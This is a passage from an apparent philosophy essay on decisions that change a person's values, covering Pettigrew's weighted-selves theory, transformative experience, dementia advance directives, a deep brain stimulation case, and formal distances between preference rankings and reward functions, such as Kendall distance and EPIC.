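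The reply is more persuasive as a claim about what people may reasonably protect. A mother who never wants to stop loving her children has good reason to refuse a drug that might make her indifferent to them. She can still accept changes in how she loves them if they come from her life with them and not from a procedure. Locking a value in place goes further than refusing such a drug. If a man of 20 had a clinic make his obedience to his father permanent, he would probably approve at 50, but the clinic would have manufactured that approval, just as the retreat manufactured Owen's.

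## Whose values should judge a choice that will change them

A young man who has a clinic fix his values for life will never disagree with his older self about them. The young Russian nobleman in Parfit's story expects such a disagreement and tries to bind his older self in advance. In several years he will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self.

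Suppose he does ask her at 50. Parfit thinks she might feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. The older man could answer that he is obviously still her husband, that he has seen more of the world, and that he is the one who will have to live without the land. Either way, she has to put his values at one age above his values at another.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit found the same problem in more ordinary lives. In 2006 she called choices such as marrying, emigrating or having a child "big decisions". A person making one knows that it will change her at the core and that she can't undo it, and she tends to keep thinking about the life she didn't choose. Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who put off having children because he feared becoming boring, as his friends had when they became fathers. He eventually had a child and did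 become boring, but he was happy. The choice was a mistake by his old standards but not by his new ones.

### One chooser, several sets of values

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, uses two kinds of number. A utility represents how much a person values an outcome, and a credence, between 0 and 1, represents how confident she is that the outcome will follow from an option. She multiplies each outcome's utility by its credence, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The theory doesn't specify which utilities to use if hers are going to change.

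Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the difficulty with two values from Schwartz's circle. Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. Conservation work has some room for self-direction and would suit her, while police work has very little and would frustrate her. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work would now.

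Philosophers have tried to find something constant by which to judge choices that will change a person's values. One might call a life prudent if it goes well by the person's own conception of what is good, but Bricker notes in *Prudence* (1980) that her conceptions at different times may conflict radically. Pettigrew considers three other attempts.

The simplest answer is to deny that the person's values change. Someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for a Friday delivery, because he wants a pleasant taste on both days. Similarly, Aneri always wants a life that she approves of while she is living it, so she should join the police. Pettigrew accepts this reasoning for ice cream but thinks it gives Aneri's present values too little weight. By this reasoning, she should accept any transformation, however drastic, that would leave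 her slightly more satisfied. The reasoning also has trouble with long projects. A novelist may care intensely about having written a book until the day she finishes it, and then stop caring. It isn't irrational for her to write the book, even though she never has what she wants while she wants it.

Another approach is to judge the choice by the person's preferences about their own values. Giang is serious about everything and would like to value frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a more light-hearted friend. This works for Giang, but these preferences can change too. If Aneri joined the police, she might also come to think that people ought to value conformity.

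The last proposed solution is that some values are objectively correct and a person's changing values are her changing estimates of them. Pettigrew thinks this would solve the problem, but only by assuming an implausibly strong theory of value.

### Choosing what one can't imagine

L. A. Paul raised a more basic difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014): a person may be unable to know her later utilities. To decide whether to have a child, people usually try to imagine what being a parent would be like. Paul argues that they can't, just as someone who had only ever seen black and white couldn't work out what red looks like. Becoming a parent will also change what they care about, so they can't predict how they will feel about it and have no utility to use in the calculation. Paul also gives the example of being offered the chance to become a vampire, when all your friends who have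 accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why.

Paul proposes making such choices on the value of discovery. A couple can decide to have a child because they want to find out what parenthood is like and who they would become, or decline because they don't. This describes some people's reasons well, but it offers limited guidance. Losing a leg would also be a revelation, and to explain why nobody should seek it out, we need some idea of how good or bad life would be afterwards.

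The main reply is that a person can learn about an experience from people who have had it. Suppose a woman finds 100 parents who resembled her before they had children. On a scale from 0 to 10, 75 of them came to value being a parent at 10 and the other 25 value it at 4. If she has no reason to think herself unusual, she can expect to value it at:

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5

She still can't imagine what parenthood is like, but she doesn't need to for the calculation. Pettigrew recommends treating uncertainty about one's own future utilities in this way, like any other uncertainty.

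Paul answers that someone who decides by such figures is not deciding authentically, because they let strangers' reactions replace their own view of how they want to live. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes a related objection that statistics may justify some confidence about the outcome without giving the person the knowledge such a choice requires. Neither objection seems decisive, because people who rely on others' reports when choosing a career or an operation can still decide for themselves how much importance to give those reports.

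The vampire example shows a more serious weakness in asking people who have already changed. If the bite makes everyone love being a vampire, their enthusiasm is a product of the bite and, like Owen's gratitude, is poor evidence that they are better off. The first people to undergo a new brain procedure would also have nobody to ask.

### A weighted average of selves

Even if the woman trusts the figure of 8.5, it represents only how her later self would value parenthood. Her present self may value it at 4. Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and to let the present self decide on behalf of the group. In his theory, the value of an option *a* is

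V(a) = the sum, over every outcome s, of P(s, given a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Each outcome *s* includes both what would happen to the person and how her values would develop. P is her present credence in *s* if she chooses *a*. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that her selves at different times in *s* assign to it. The weights α₁ to αₙ, which add up to 1, represent how much each self's utility counts. She should choose the option with the highest V.

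The formula uses only her present credences but averages utilities from her whole life. Pettigrew's reason is that beliefs have the common aim of being true. If she reasons well, her present beliefs already take account of what she used to think and what she expects to learn, so no other self can complain of being ignored. Utilities have no common aim, at least if no values are objectively correct, so a future self could reasonably complain if the present self consulted only her own utilities.

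In a made-up example, Leila is 35 and deciding whether to adopt a child. At 25 she wanted to be a mother. She is now happier with the idea of a child-free life, but thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that adopting would change her values.

| Outcome | Her credence | Value to Leila at 25 | Value to Leila now | Value to Leila at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She adopts and her values change | 0.75 if she adopts | 6 | 4 | 10 |
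| She adopts and her values stay the same | 0.25 if she adopts | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| She stays child-free | 1 if she doesn't adopt | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose she ignores her past self and gives equal weight to her present and future selves. Adopting is then worth 7 (the average of 4 and 10) if her values change and 4 if they don't. Its overall value is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 4 = 6.25, which is less than the 7 for staying child-free. Some other weights would reverse the choice.

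| Weight at 25 | Weight now | Weight at 45 | Adopting | Child-free | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | Child-free |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 7 | Child-free |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.15 | 7 | Adopting |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 6 | Adopting |

If her past self has no say, adopting comes out ahead only when her future self has more than two thirds of the weight. Adopting also comes out ahead if her 25-year-old self has a fifth of the weight and her present and future selves split the rest equally.

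Pettigrew argues against asking each self which option she favours and combining the verdicts. In his example, two friends, Maura and Noni, are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would give the biography a utility of 3 and the drama −5, and Noni would do the reverse. Each is 75 per cent sure that it is the film she would like, so each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. Staying at home has a utility of 0, so both want to go. But whichever film it is, one of them will enjoy it and the other will hate it, for an average utility of −1. They agree only because they hold opposite beliefs about which film it is. Averaging their utilities for each possible film shows that going is worse than staying at home, which combining their verdicts would miss.

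The example also reveals a weakness in Pettigrew's method, which he takes from Matthias Hild. If the friends list "seeing *Washington*" as a single outcome, its average utility is 1, but if they list the two films separately, the average is −1. To avoid such reversals, Pettigrew requires the chooser to describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more wouldn't change how any of her selves valued them. This is demanding because Leila would have to foresee everything she might care about at 45, including things that mean nothing to her now.

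### Comparing and weighing the selves

Leila's calculation assumes that a 10 at 45 means the same as a 10 today. But the same values can be represented on different scales. Doubling all of a person's utilities and adding 1, for example, would leave the values they represent unchanged. The choice of scale doesn't matter while Leila uses only one, but averaging two selves on different scales is as meaningless as averaging Celsius readings with Fahrenheit ones. New parents may just describe everything more intensely. If the mother's 10 were only an 8 on Leila's present scale, adopting would score 6.1 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and Leila should stay child-free after all.

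One way to match the scales, which Pettigrew calls the zero-one rule, is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But this rules out a person coming to care more, or less, about everything, so it would miss the effects of a long depression, as centred questionnaire scores do. A more promising method is to measure both scales against a difference that has mattered equally to her throughout, such as that between a day with a migraine and a day without one. Choosing that difference also involves a guess, but people make similar guesses when they judge that one friend minds a cancelled holiday more than another does.

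Giving weight to past selves is harder to defend. A man of 40 has no reason to drive trains because he longed to at six. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in the emotional side of life and now wants to study physics. If friends invited her to join a band, accepting out of loyalty to her former self would be strange. Pettigrew answers that past selves count when the present self owes them something. In a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate, titled *Choosing for Changing Selves* like the book, he suggests that a person may have an obligation to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is. If Leila at 25 had given up travelling to save for a house with room for a child, Leila at 35 might owe her something. But it isn't clear how anyone could repay a person who no longer exists in the relevant sense, and the debt seems a weak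 reason for Leila to raise a child she doesn't want.

Burri's main complaint in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) is that Pettigrew places few limits on how much weight each self gets. She discusses Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Under Pettigrew's formula, he should sign only if his present self has enough weight, so the formula doesn't help him decide. Pettigrew suggests that it is reasonable, though not required, to give more weight to selves to whom one is more psychologically connected, in Parfit's sense. This favours Fernando's present self, so he should sign.

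Burri replies with the reverse case, in which Fernanda wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values deserve more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's formula can accommodate this too, which supports Burri's point that the formula leaves the hardest question open. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any other work in decision theory could do much better.

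Another drawback of weighting by connectedness is that it discounts a later self's misery as well as her happiness. Suppose a law student values becoming a partner at 9, but would value it at 1 by the time she became one. With equal weights, the career scores 5. If she gives her later self a weight of only 0.2 and her present self 0.8, because they will have so little in common, it scores 7.4. The less the two selves have in common, the better the career scores, even though the later self has to do the job. Arif Ahmed objects that people who discount their future selves can be open to exploitation. For example, they might pay for a commitment now and pay again later to escape it. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make a person irrational.

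### When the choice determines who will judge it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Krister Bykvist (2006) considers choices that affect the preferences by which a person will later judge them. His example is someone who would wish he were single if he married and wish he were married if he stayed single. This person can't decide by asking what his future self would prefer, because his two possible future selves disagree.

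Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, ignores what each possible self thinks of the other's life. He argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how that person feels about it while living it. The table applies one of his sets of numbers to his example of a philosopher who could teach in Oxford or play the fiddle in Sweden. Positive numbers mean that the philosopher favours a life, and negative numbers mean that he dislikes it.

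| | His attitude to the Oxford life | His attitude to the Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
| If he lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If he lives in Sweden | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist concludes that Sweden is better for the philosopher, even though he will prefer the Oxford life wherever he lives. Bykvist compares only how the philosopher will feel about the life he actually leads. He will like his life if he goes to Sweden (6) and feel nothing much about it if he goes to Oxford (0). In Sweden he may sometimes wish he had gone to Oxford, but the 6 should already include any pain this causes him.

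Pettigrew's formula partly matches this, since only the selves who exist in an outcome score it. But it also counts the present self's view of each outcome, which Bykvist's comparison leaves out. This matters when an option would make the person easy to please. Suppose a procedure would make the sculptor from an earlier section delighted with an office job. She values her present life at 8 and the office job at 1, but after the procedure she would value the job at 10. Bykvist's comparison of 8 with 10 favours the procedure. Pettigrew's average favours it only if her later self has more than seven ninths of the weight.

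Bykvist could reply that he counts only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and that the sculptor's delight might not qualify. That restriction is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how she acquired her new values, which his comparison can't determine. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life and sets aside conflicts between attitudes held at different times, so the Russian's wife can't use his theory to decide what to do.

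Bykvist's distinction between ideals and desires that are conditional on their own persistence is more useful to her. A man may want to marry only if he will still want to be married afterwards, which makes his desire conditional. But someone whose ideal is honesty wants to be honest in later life even if he has stopped caring about honesty by then. The Russian's wish to give away his land is an ideal of this sort, so it would be a mistake to treat it like a passing taste for sorbet. This explains why he wants to bind his older self, but it doesn't show that he is entitled to.

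### Advance directives in dementia

A person who signs an advance directive, which sets out the medical treatment she would want if she could no longer decide, is in much the same position as the Russian. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient with Alzheimer's disease, known as Margo. A medical student who visited her found her cheerful. She read mystery novels but seemed to jump around in them at random, she painted the same picture repeatedly, and she enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that, years earlier, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after becoming demented. He asked what her doctors should do if she then caught pneumonia.

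Dworkin argued that they should let Margo die. People have experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they think good. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but on his view she can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole. She could when she signed the directive, so that decision still has authority.

Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, objected in 1995 that many people don't think of their lives as a whole in this way. People who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like, and may wrongly assume it is always miserable. Unlike a competent patient who has refused treatment, Margo can't change her mind once she learns what it is like. Dresser added that if dementia weakens the psychological links between the earlier and later self enough, the directive may come close to one person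 deciding that another should die. In her view, doctors should mainly consider the patient in front of them, who is enjoying her life.

In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejected Dworkin's assumption that someone must be able to survey her whole life in order to value things. In her view, it is enough that a person thinks some things are worth wanting, would consider it a mistake to stop caring about them, and judges herself by them. Many people in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's can do this. One patient she discusses took pride in helping with a research project and looked down on the games at his day centre. He might need help to act on his values, but they were his present values, and Jaworska thinks carers should respect them.

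If Jaworska is right, the important question about a patient is whether she still values things, and the answer may change as the disease progresses. While she does, the conflict is between the earlier values expressed in her directive and her present ones, as in the Russian's case, and it is hard to see why the earlier ones should always take priority. Once she can only feel pleasure and pain, Dworkin's argument is stronger, though Dresser can still ask why a contented woman should die for an ideal she no longer understands. Pettigrew's average can't resolve this, because it is a theory for someone choosing on behalf of all her selves. Margo can't choose, so other people would have to set the weights for her.

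### A patient with his stimulator switched off

In the Dutch case mentioned earlier, the doctors could choose which state their patient was in when they consulted him. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had been treated with deep brain stimulation for three years. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. They could find no setting that controlled the Parkinson's without making him manic.

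A patient had to choose whether to receive stimulation. Without it, he would live in a nursing home with a clear mind but a body that hardly moved. With it, he would move reasonably well but be manic and live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide only then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

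It makes sense that the doctors asked him with the stimulator off, since a manic man may be unable to weigh the alternatives. They did so because he was competent then, and his unstimulated values did not have authority just because they came first or had changed least. He also did not choose to stay as he was. A rule of minimising change in his values or character would probably have sent him to the nursing home, against his considered decision. Being bedridden was one of the two lives he had to compare, and he knew it from experience, so his desperation to escape it need not mean that he was unable to decide freely.

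Unlike the Russian, the patient had not permanently given up the power to reverse his decision. If his doctors could switch the stimulator off from time to time, they could ask whether he still wanted the arrangement. A harder case would be a patient who refused stimulation when it was off and begged for it when it was on. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, propose asking whether patients experience a change in their sense of self as disruptive or liberating. That is a sensible question for most patients, but this one might answer it differently at each setting. If he was competent at only one setting, the answer he gave there could settle the matter. If he was competent at both, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each answer.

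### When to choose the smallest change

A rule that people should choose the option that changes their values least is easiest to justify when the options are otherwise equally good. For example, two operations might offer a woman the same chance of survival and the same health afterwards, but one would leave her less attached to her family. Her later self can expect to be no worse off if she chooses the other, so her present values can reasonably decide which operation she has.

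The rule is also reasonable when she has little idea what the changed person's life would be like, or when the procedure would make her approve of the result whatever it was. Her later self's utility in Pettigrew's formula would then be little more than a guess, while she can judge fairly well what she would lose by her present standards. She has even more reason to be cautious if she could not undo the change and it threatens an ideal she wants to keep whether or not she would miss it, such as honesty or her love for her children. Someone offered a new taste in music has much less reason to refuse.

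In other cases, minimising change favours the present self. By that rule, Fernanda should protect her wish for portraits, and a cruel man should stay cruel. Leila should have protected her values at 25, when she wanted children. If she had succeeded, she would not now have the values that incline her to stay child-free. A 35-year-old who insists on keeping her present values claims an authority over her 45-year-old self that she wouldn't grant her 25-year-old self over her now.

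Leila's values at 45 will probably differ from her present ones even if she never adopts, because of ordinary drift. If she wants to count change against adopting, she should count only the change that adopting would add.

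## Formal definitions of the smallest change in values

To choose the option that changes her values least, a person needs a way to tell which of two changes is smaller. Logicians start from a single new preference and ask what she would have to give up to stay consistent. Economists and computer scientists more often measure a distance between her old ranking and her new one.

### Giving up no more than necessary

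The logicians' approach began with beliefs. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how rational people should revise their beliefs, now known as AGM after their initials. Suppose a man believes that his sister is at work and that she always drives there, and then he sees her car outside her house. He can't keep both beliefs, but he has no reason to stop believing that she is an accountant. Under AGM, he should accept the new information, restore consistency and otherwise keep as many of his beliefs as he can. He chooses between the beliefs about work and driving using a ranking of his beliefs by how firmly he holds them.

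The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson extended this approach to preferences. As Alechina, Liu and Logan explain in *Efficient minimal preference change*, he distinguished four kinds of change: acquiring a preference, dropping one, adding an option and removing an option. A new preference can conflict with existing ones because rational preferences are supposed to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Under Hansson's rule, the person adopts the new preference and changes as few other comparisons between options as possible. The person can also mark some comparisons to be changed last.

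*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) gives three reasons for revising preferences this cautiously. Revising preferences takes effort. An old preference may preserve the result of reasoning that the person has since forgotten. Stable preferences support her identity and long-term plans. The first reason has little force for a brain procedure, which might change a patient's preferences without effort on her part, but the other two apply fully.

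### A tie between two revisions

Grüne-Yanoff describes a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After sampling the menus again, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. She can revise her ranking as follows:

1. Her old ranking contains three comparisons: Afghan over Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi over Chinese, and Afghan over Chinese.
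2. She replaces the third with its opposite, Chinese over Afghan.
3. She can't keep both of the others, because together they imply Afghan over Chinese.
4. She therefore reverses at least one of them, which leaves three possible rankings.

| New ranking, best first | Afghan over Bangladeshi | Bangladeshi over Chinese | Comparisons reversed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Kept | Reversed | 2 |
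| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Reversed | Kept | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | Reversed | Reversed | 3 |

Minimal change rules out the last ranking but allows both of the others. In one, the Chinese restaurant has risen from the bottom to the top, and in the other, the Afghan restaurant has fallen from the top to the bottom.

Haret and Wallner show in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* that no distance can break the tie if it ignores the restaurants' names and is the same in both directions. Suppose the old ranking is ABC and the two candidates are CAB and BCA. Renaming A to C, B to A and C to B turns the pair ABC and BCA into the pair CAB and ABC. Since renaming doesn't change the distance, and neither does the order of the pair, both candidates are equally far from the old ranking.

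Staying undecided doesn't easily solve the diner's problem either. The two candidates share only one comparison, Chinese over Afghan, and someone committed only to that might also hold the third ranking, which reverses everything. To settle on one ranking, she has to say which of her old comparisons she would be more reluctant to give up. Haret and Wallner build their second model on this information, and *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* similarly treats a person's more trusted preferences as anchors.

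Longer lists produce more ties. Suppose a woman ranks ten values and comes to consider the last more important than the first. By the same reasoning, nine revisions tie for the smallest, each reversing nine of the 45 pairs. One moves her least important value to the top and another moves her most important value to the bottom, so gaining a new passion and losing an old one are the same size of change when measured by reversed pairs.

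### Finding the smallest change

Alechina and colleagues asked how much computation it takes to find a minimal change. In their example, Alice prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas, and she holds every preference that follows from these by transitivity. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. Before she can add this preference, she has to drop her preference for apples over bananas and at least one preference from every chain that implies it. One chain runs through pears and another through oranges, so she must drop at least three preferences. In general, the minimum is one more than the number of options ranked between the two.

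The paper gives two ways for Alice to do this. She can drop her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, or her preferences for apples over pears and oranges. (A third way works equally well, which is to drop apples over pears and oranges over bananas.)

A computer can find one of these solutions quickly, in time proportional to the number of options. Dropping several preferences at once is much harder. Alechina and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. They also note that a fast method exists when the preferences to be dropped don't interact.

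The difficulty arises because an early choice can increase the number of changes needed later. Suppose a man prefers jazz to folk and folk to opera, and therefore jazz to opera. He wants to drop his preferences for jazz over opera and for jazz over folk. If he drops jazz over opera first, he must also drop either jazz over folk or folk over opera, because together they imply the preference he is dropping. He might choose folk over opera, which is a minimal change at that point. He then still has to drop jazz over folk, so he loses three preferences in total. Had he looked ahead, he would have dropped jazz over folk instead and lost only two.

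A computer can check all 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten values, so the amount of computation hardly matters for a short list of broad values. But the man's mistake is possible on a list of any length, so a person who changes in stages may lose more than she needed to, even if each stage was the smallest change possible at the time.

### Strength of preference

Hansson's model records only which of two options a person prefers. Richard Bradley's Bayesian model also records how much she wants each one, and it keeps her wants separate from her beliefs. It gives her a probability for everything she might believe and a desirability for everything she might want. If her beliefs stay the same but some desirabilities change, the new desirability of any prospect X is

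v\*(X) = v(X) + the sum, over every i, of [v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ, given X)

Here v is an option's desirability to a person before the change, v\* is its desirability afterwards, and A₁, A₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one will come true. Suppose living near her parents becomes 4 points more desirable to a woman, while the desirability of living far away stays the same. A job in her home town would give her a 90 per cent chance of living near them, so its desirability rises by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A job abroad would leave a 10 per cent chance, so its desirability rises by 0.4. The formula assumes that her preferences between the jobs would not have changed if she already knew where she would live.

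This captures how a change in one value usually spreads to many particular preferences, which Hansson's rule leaves out. But Grüne-Yanoff points out that the formula doesn't help the diner. The three restaurants are the basic possibilities, so the formula only returns the new desirabilities she puts in, and all three rankings remain open. He attributes this gap to the model's neglect of conservatism. The criticism is fair, although Hansson's rule does only slightly better here, since it leaves two rankings open unless she has marked a comparison to change last. The two traditions may also be closer than the dispute suggests, since *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* finds that, under suitable conditions, a rule of minimal change in preferences reproduces the standard Bayesian rule for updating beliefs.

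Grüne-Yanoff considers two measures of similarity between old and new desirabilities. One counts the options whose desirability has changed. The other divides each desirability by the average for its set and adds up the differences between old and new. The table uses invented numbers to show that the two measures can give conflicting results.

| | Afghan | Bangladeshi | Chinese | Options changed | Sum of differences |
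|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Chinese rises above the rest | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.67 |
| All three nearly equal | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.10 |

The sum of differences is smallest for the last row, where the diner has reversed all three comparisons but hardly cares where she eats. Counting reversed comparisons would have ruled that row out. The sum also depends on where she puts zero on her scale. Adding 10 to every number would shrink the differences without changing what she wants.

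### Kendall distance and its axioms

The simplest distance between two rankings is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite order in the two rankings. It also equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one ranking into the other.

John Kemeny argued for this distance from axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable measure should meet. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, use a shortened version of his list for rankings without ties:

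1. The distance is zero only between identical rankings, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third ranking.
2. Renaming the items makes no difference.
3. A detour through a third ranking adds nothing to the distance exactly when that ranking lies between the other two, meaning that it agrees with at least one of them about every pair.
4. The smallest distance above zero is 1.

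They prove that only the Kendall distance meets all four axioms. The core of the proof compares two ways to rearrange three items from the order 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3. One route swaps the top two, then the bottom two, then the top two again. The other swaps the bottom two, then the top two, then the bottom two again. By the third axiom, both routes have the same total length. If a swap at the top has length t and a swap at the bottom has length b, then 2t + b = 2b + t, so t = b.

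The axioms therefore imply that a swap adds the same distance wherever in the ranking it occurs, so someone who thinks that swaps among her most important values matter more should reject at least one axiom. Farnoud and colleagues weaken the third. They require only that, when two rankings disagree about more than one pair, going from one to the other through some ranking between them adds nothing to the distance. They also allow some swaps to add no distance. The distances that satisfy the weaker axioms are the weighted Kendall distances, in which a swap at each position has its own weight, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of swaps that turns one into the other.

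### Two procedures and a reversed verdict

A made-up example shows how much the weights matter. A woman ranks five values in the order benevolence (A), self-direction (B), achievement (C), stimulation (D) and tradition (E). Procedure X would change the order to B, A, C, D, E, while procedure Y would change it to A, B, E, D, C.

X reverses one pair, so its Kendall distance is 1. Y reverses three pairs (C and D, C and E, and D and E), so its distance is 3, and X is the smaller change by this measure. Now suppose that a swap adds 6 to the distance if it is between the first and second places, 3 if it is between the second and third, and 1 if it is between the third and fourth or the fourth and fifth. X now has a weighted distance of 6 because it changes her most important value. Y is the smaller change, with a weighted distance of 3, because it needs three swaps in the bottom three places and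 each adds 1.

Giving more weight to swaps near the top of a ranking doesn't always make Y the smaller change. In an example about rankings of cities, Farnoud and colleagues let the weight of a swap fall by a tenth with each step down the list. X then has a total weight of 1 and Y about 2.27, so X is still smaller. If the two lowest swaps have equal weight, Y becomes smaller only when a swap at the top has more than three times that weight.

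The weights so far are arbitrary. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, derive weights from what people would choose. They compare the best option under each of the two rankings for every menu, meaning every set of two or more available options. Each menu where the best option differs adds 2 to the distance, 1 for the option no longer chosen and 1 for the option that replaces it.

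With five items there are 26 menus. X changes the choice in every menu that contains both A and B. Each of the other three items can be present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such menus, and X has a distance of 16. Y changes the choice only in the four menus that contain neither A nor B, so it has a distance of 8.

| Measure | X | Y | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall distance | 1 | 3 | X |
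| Swaps get a tenth cheaper at each step down | 1 | 2.27 | X |
| Swaps cost 6, 3, 1 and 1 | 6 | 3 | Y |
| Choices from every menu | 16 | 8 | Y |

Nishimura and Ok also show that their choice-based distance handles indecision better than the usual extension of the Kendall distance to incomplete rankings. Suppose someone ranks four options, then either swaps the second with the last or becomes unable to compare any of them. The extended Kendall distance is 6 for both changes. The choice-based distance is 8 for the swap and 17 for the indecision, because someone who can't compare the options might pick anything from any menu. A clinician would presumably agree that the second change is worse. However, the choice-based distance can't distinguish a person who finds all the options equally good from one who finds them impossible to compare.

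Measuring a change by the choices it alters makes sense for options such as restaurants or jobs. It is harder to apply to values, because people don't choose directly between values such as benevolence and self-direction. They choose between actions that each serve several values. The measure also counts every menu equally, although the woman may rarely face a choice in which her two most important values conflict. If she instead often faces choices in which achievement and tradition conflict, Y would alter more of what she does. Nishimura and Ok let the user give some options more weight than others, but these weights don't account for how often each menu arises.

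### Distances between utilities

A ranking can't show whether the woman cares about benevolence slightly more than self-direction or far more. Utilities can, but their scale and zero point are arbitrary, so the distance between two sets of utilities that differ only in scale or zero point should be zero.

One solution is to use the correlation between the two sets of numbers, which stays the same if someone multiplies either set by a positive number or adds a constant to it. The Pearson distance converts a correlation ρ into a distance:

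distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

It runs from 0, when the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, to 1, when they are exactly opposed. The table shows it for procedures X and Y, which both produce the new ranking by rearranging the woman's utilities among her values.

| Utilities of A, B, C, D and E before | Distance for X | Distance for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 3, 2, 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

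In the first row, benevolence and self-direction matter almost equally to the woman, so swapping them changes little. In the second row, benevolence matters far more to her than anything else, and X is three times as large a change as Y. Her ranking is the same in both rows, so any distance based on that ranking alone would be the same for both.

Removing the scale also loses information. If a long depression halved all her utilities, the distance between her old and new utilities would be zero, so she would need to measure that change separately, as with centred questionnaire scores.

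### EPIC, a distance between reward functions

Correlation alone is not enough when utilities are assigned to the steps of a life rather than to its outcomes. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number of points for each step, which consists of taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

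EPIC ignores differences in scale, zero point and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering certain states and subtracts it on leaving them. Over a long series of steps, the bonuses and deductions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. The program can't change its starting state, so the best course of action stays the same.

To remove the bonuses, Gleave and colleagues convert each reward function R into a standard form:

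C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and a randomly drawn action A. The discount γ is the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. The conversion uses the average rewards for a random step out of the new state, the old state, and a random state. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two standard forms.

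In a made-up example, a woman spends each day at home or at work, and γ is 0.5. One reward function gives her 2 points for each day at work and none for each day at home. Another gives her 4 points for going to work, takes away 4 for going home, and gives her none for staying where she is.

| Step | First function | Second function | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | −1 |
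| Home to work | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Work to home | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Work to work | 2 | 0 | 1 |

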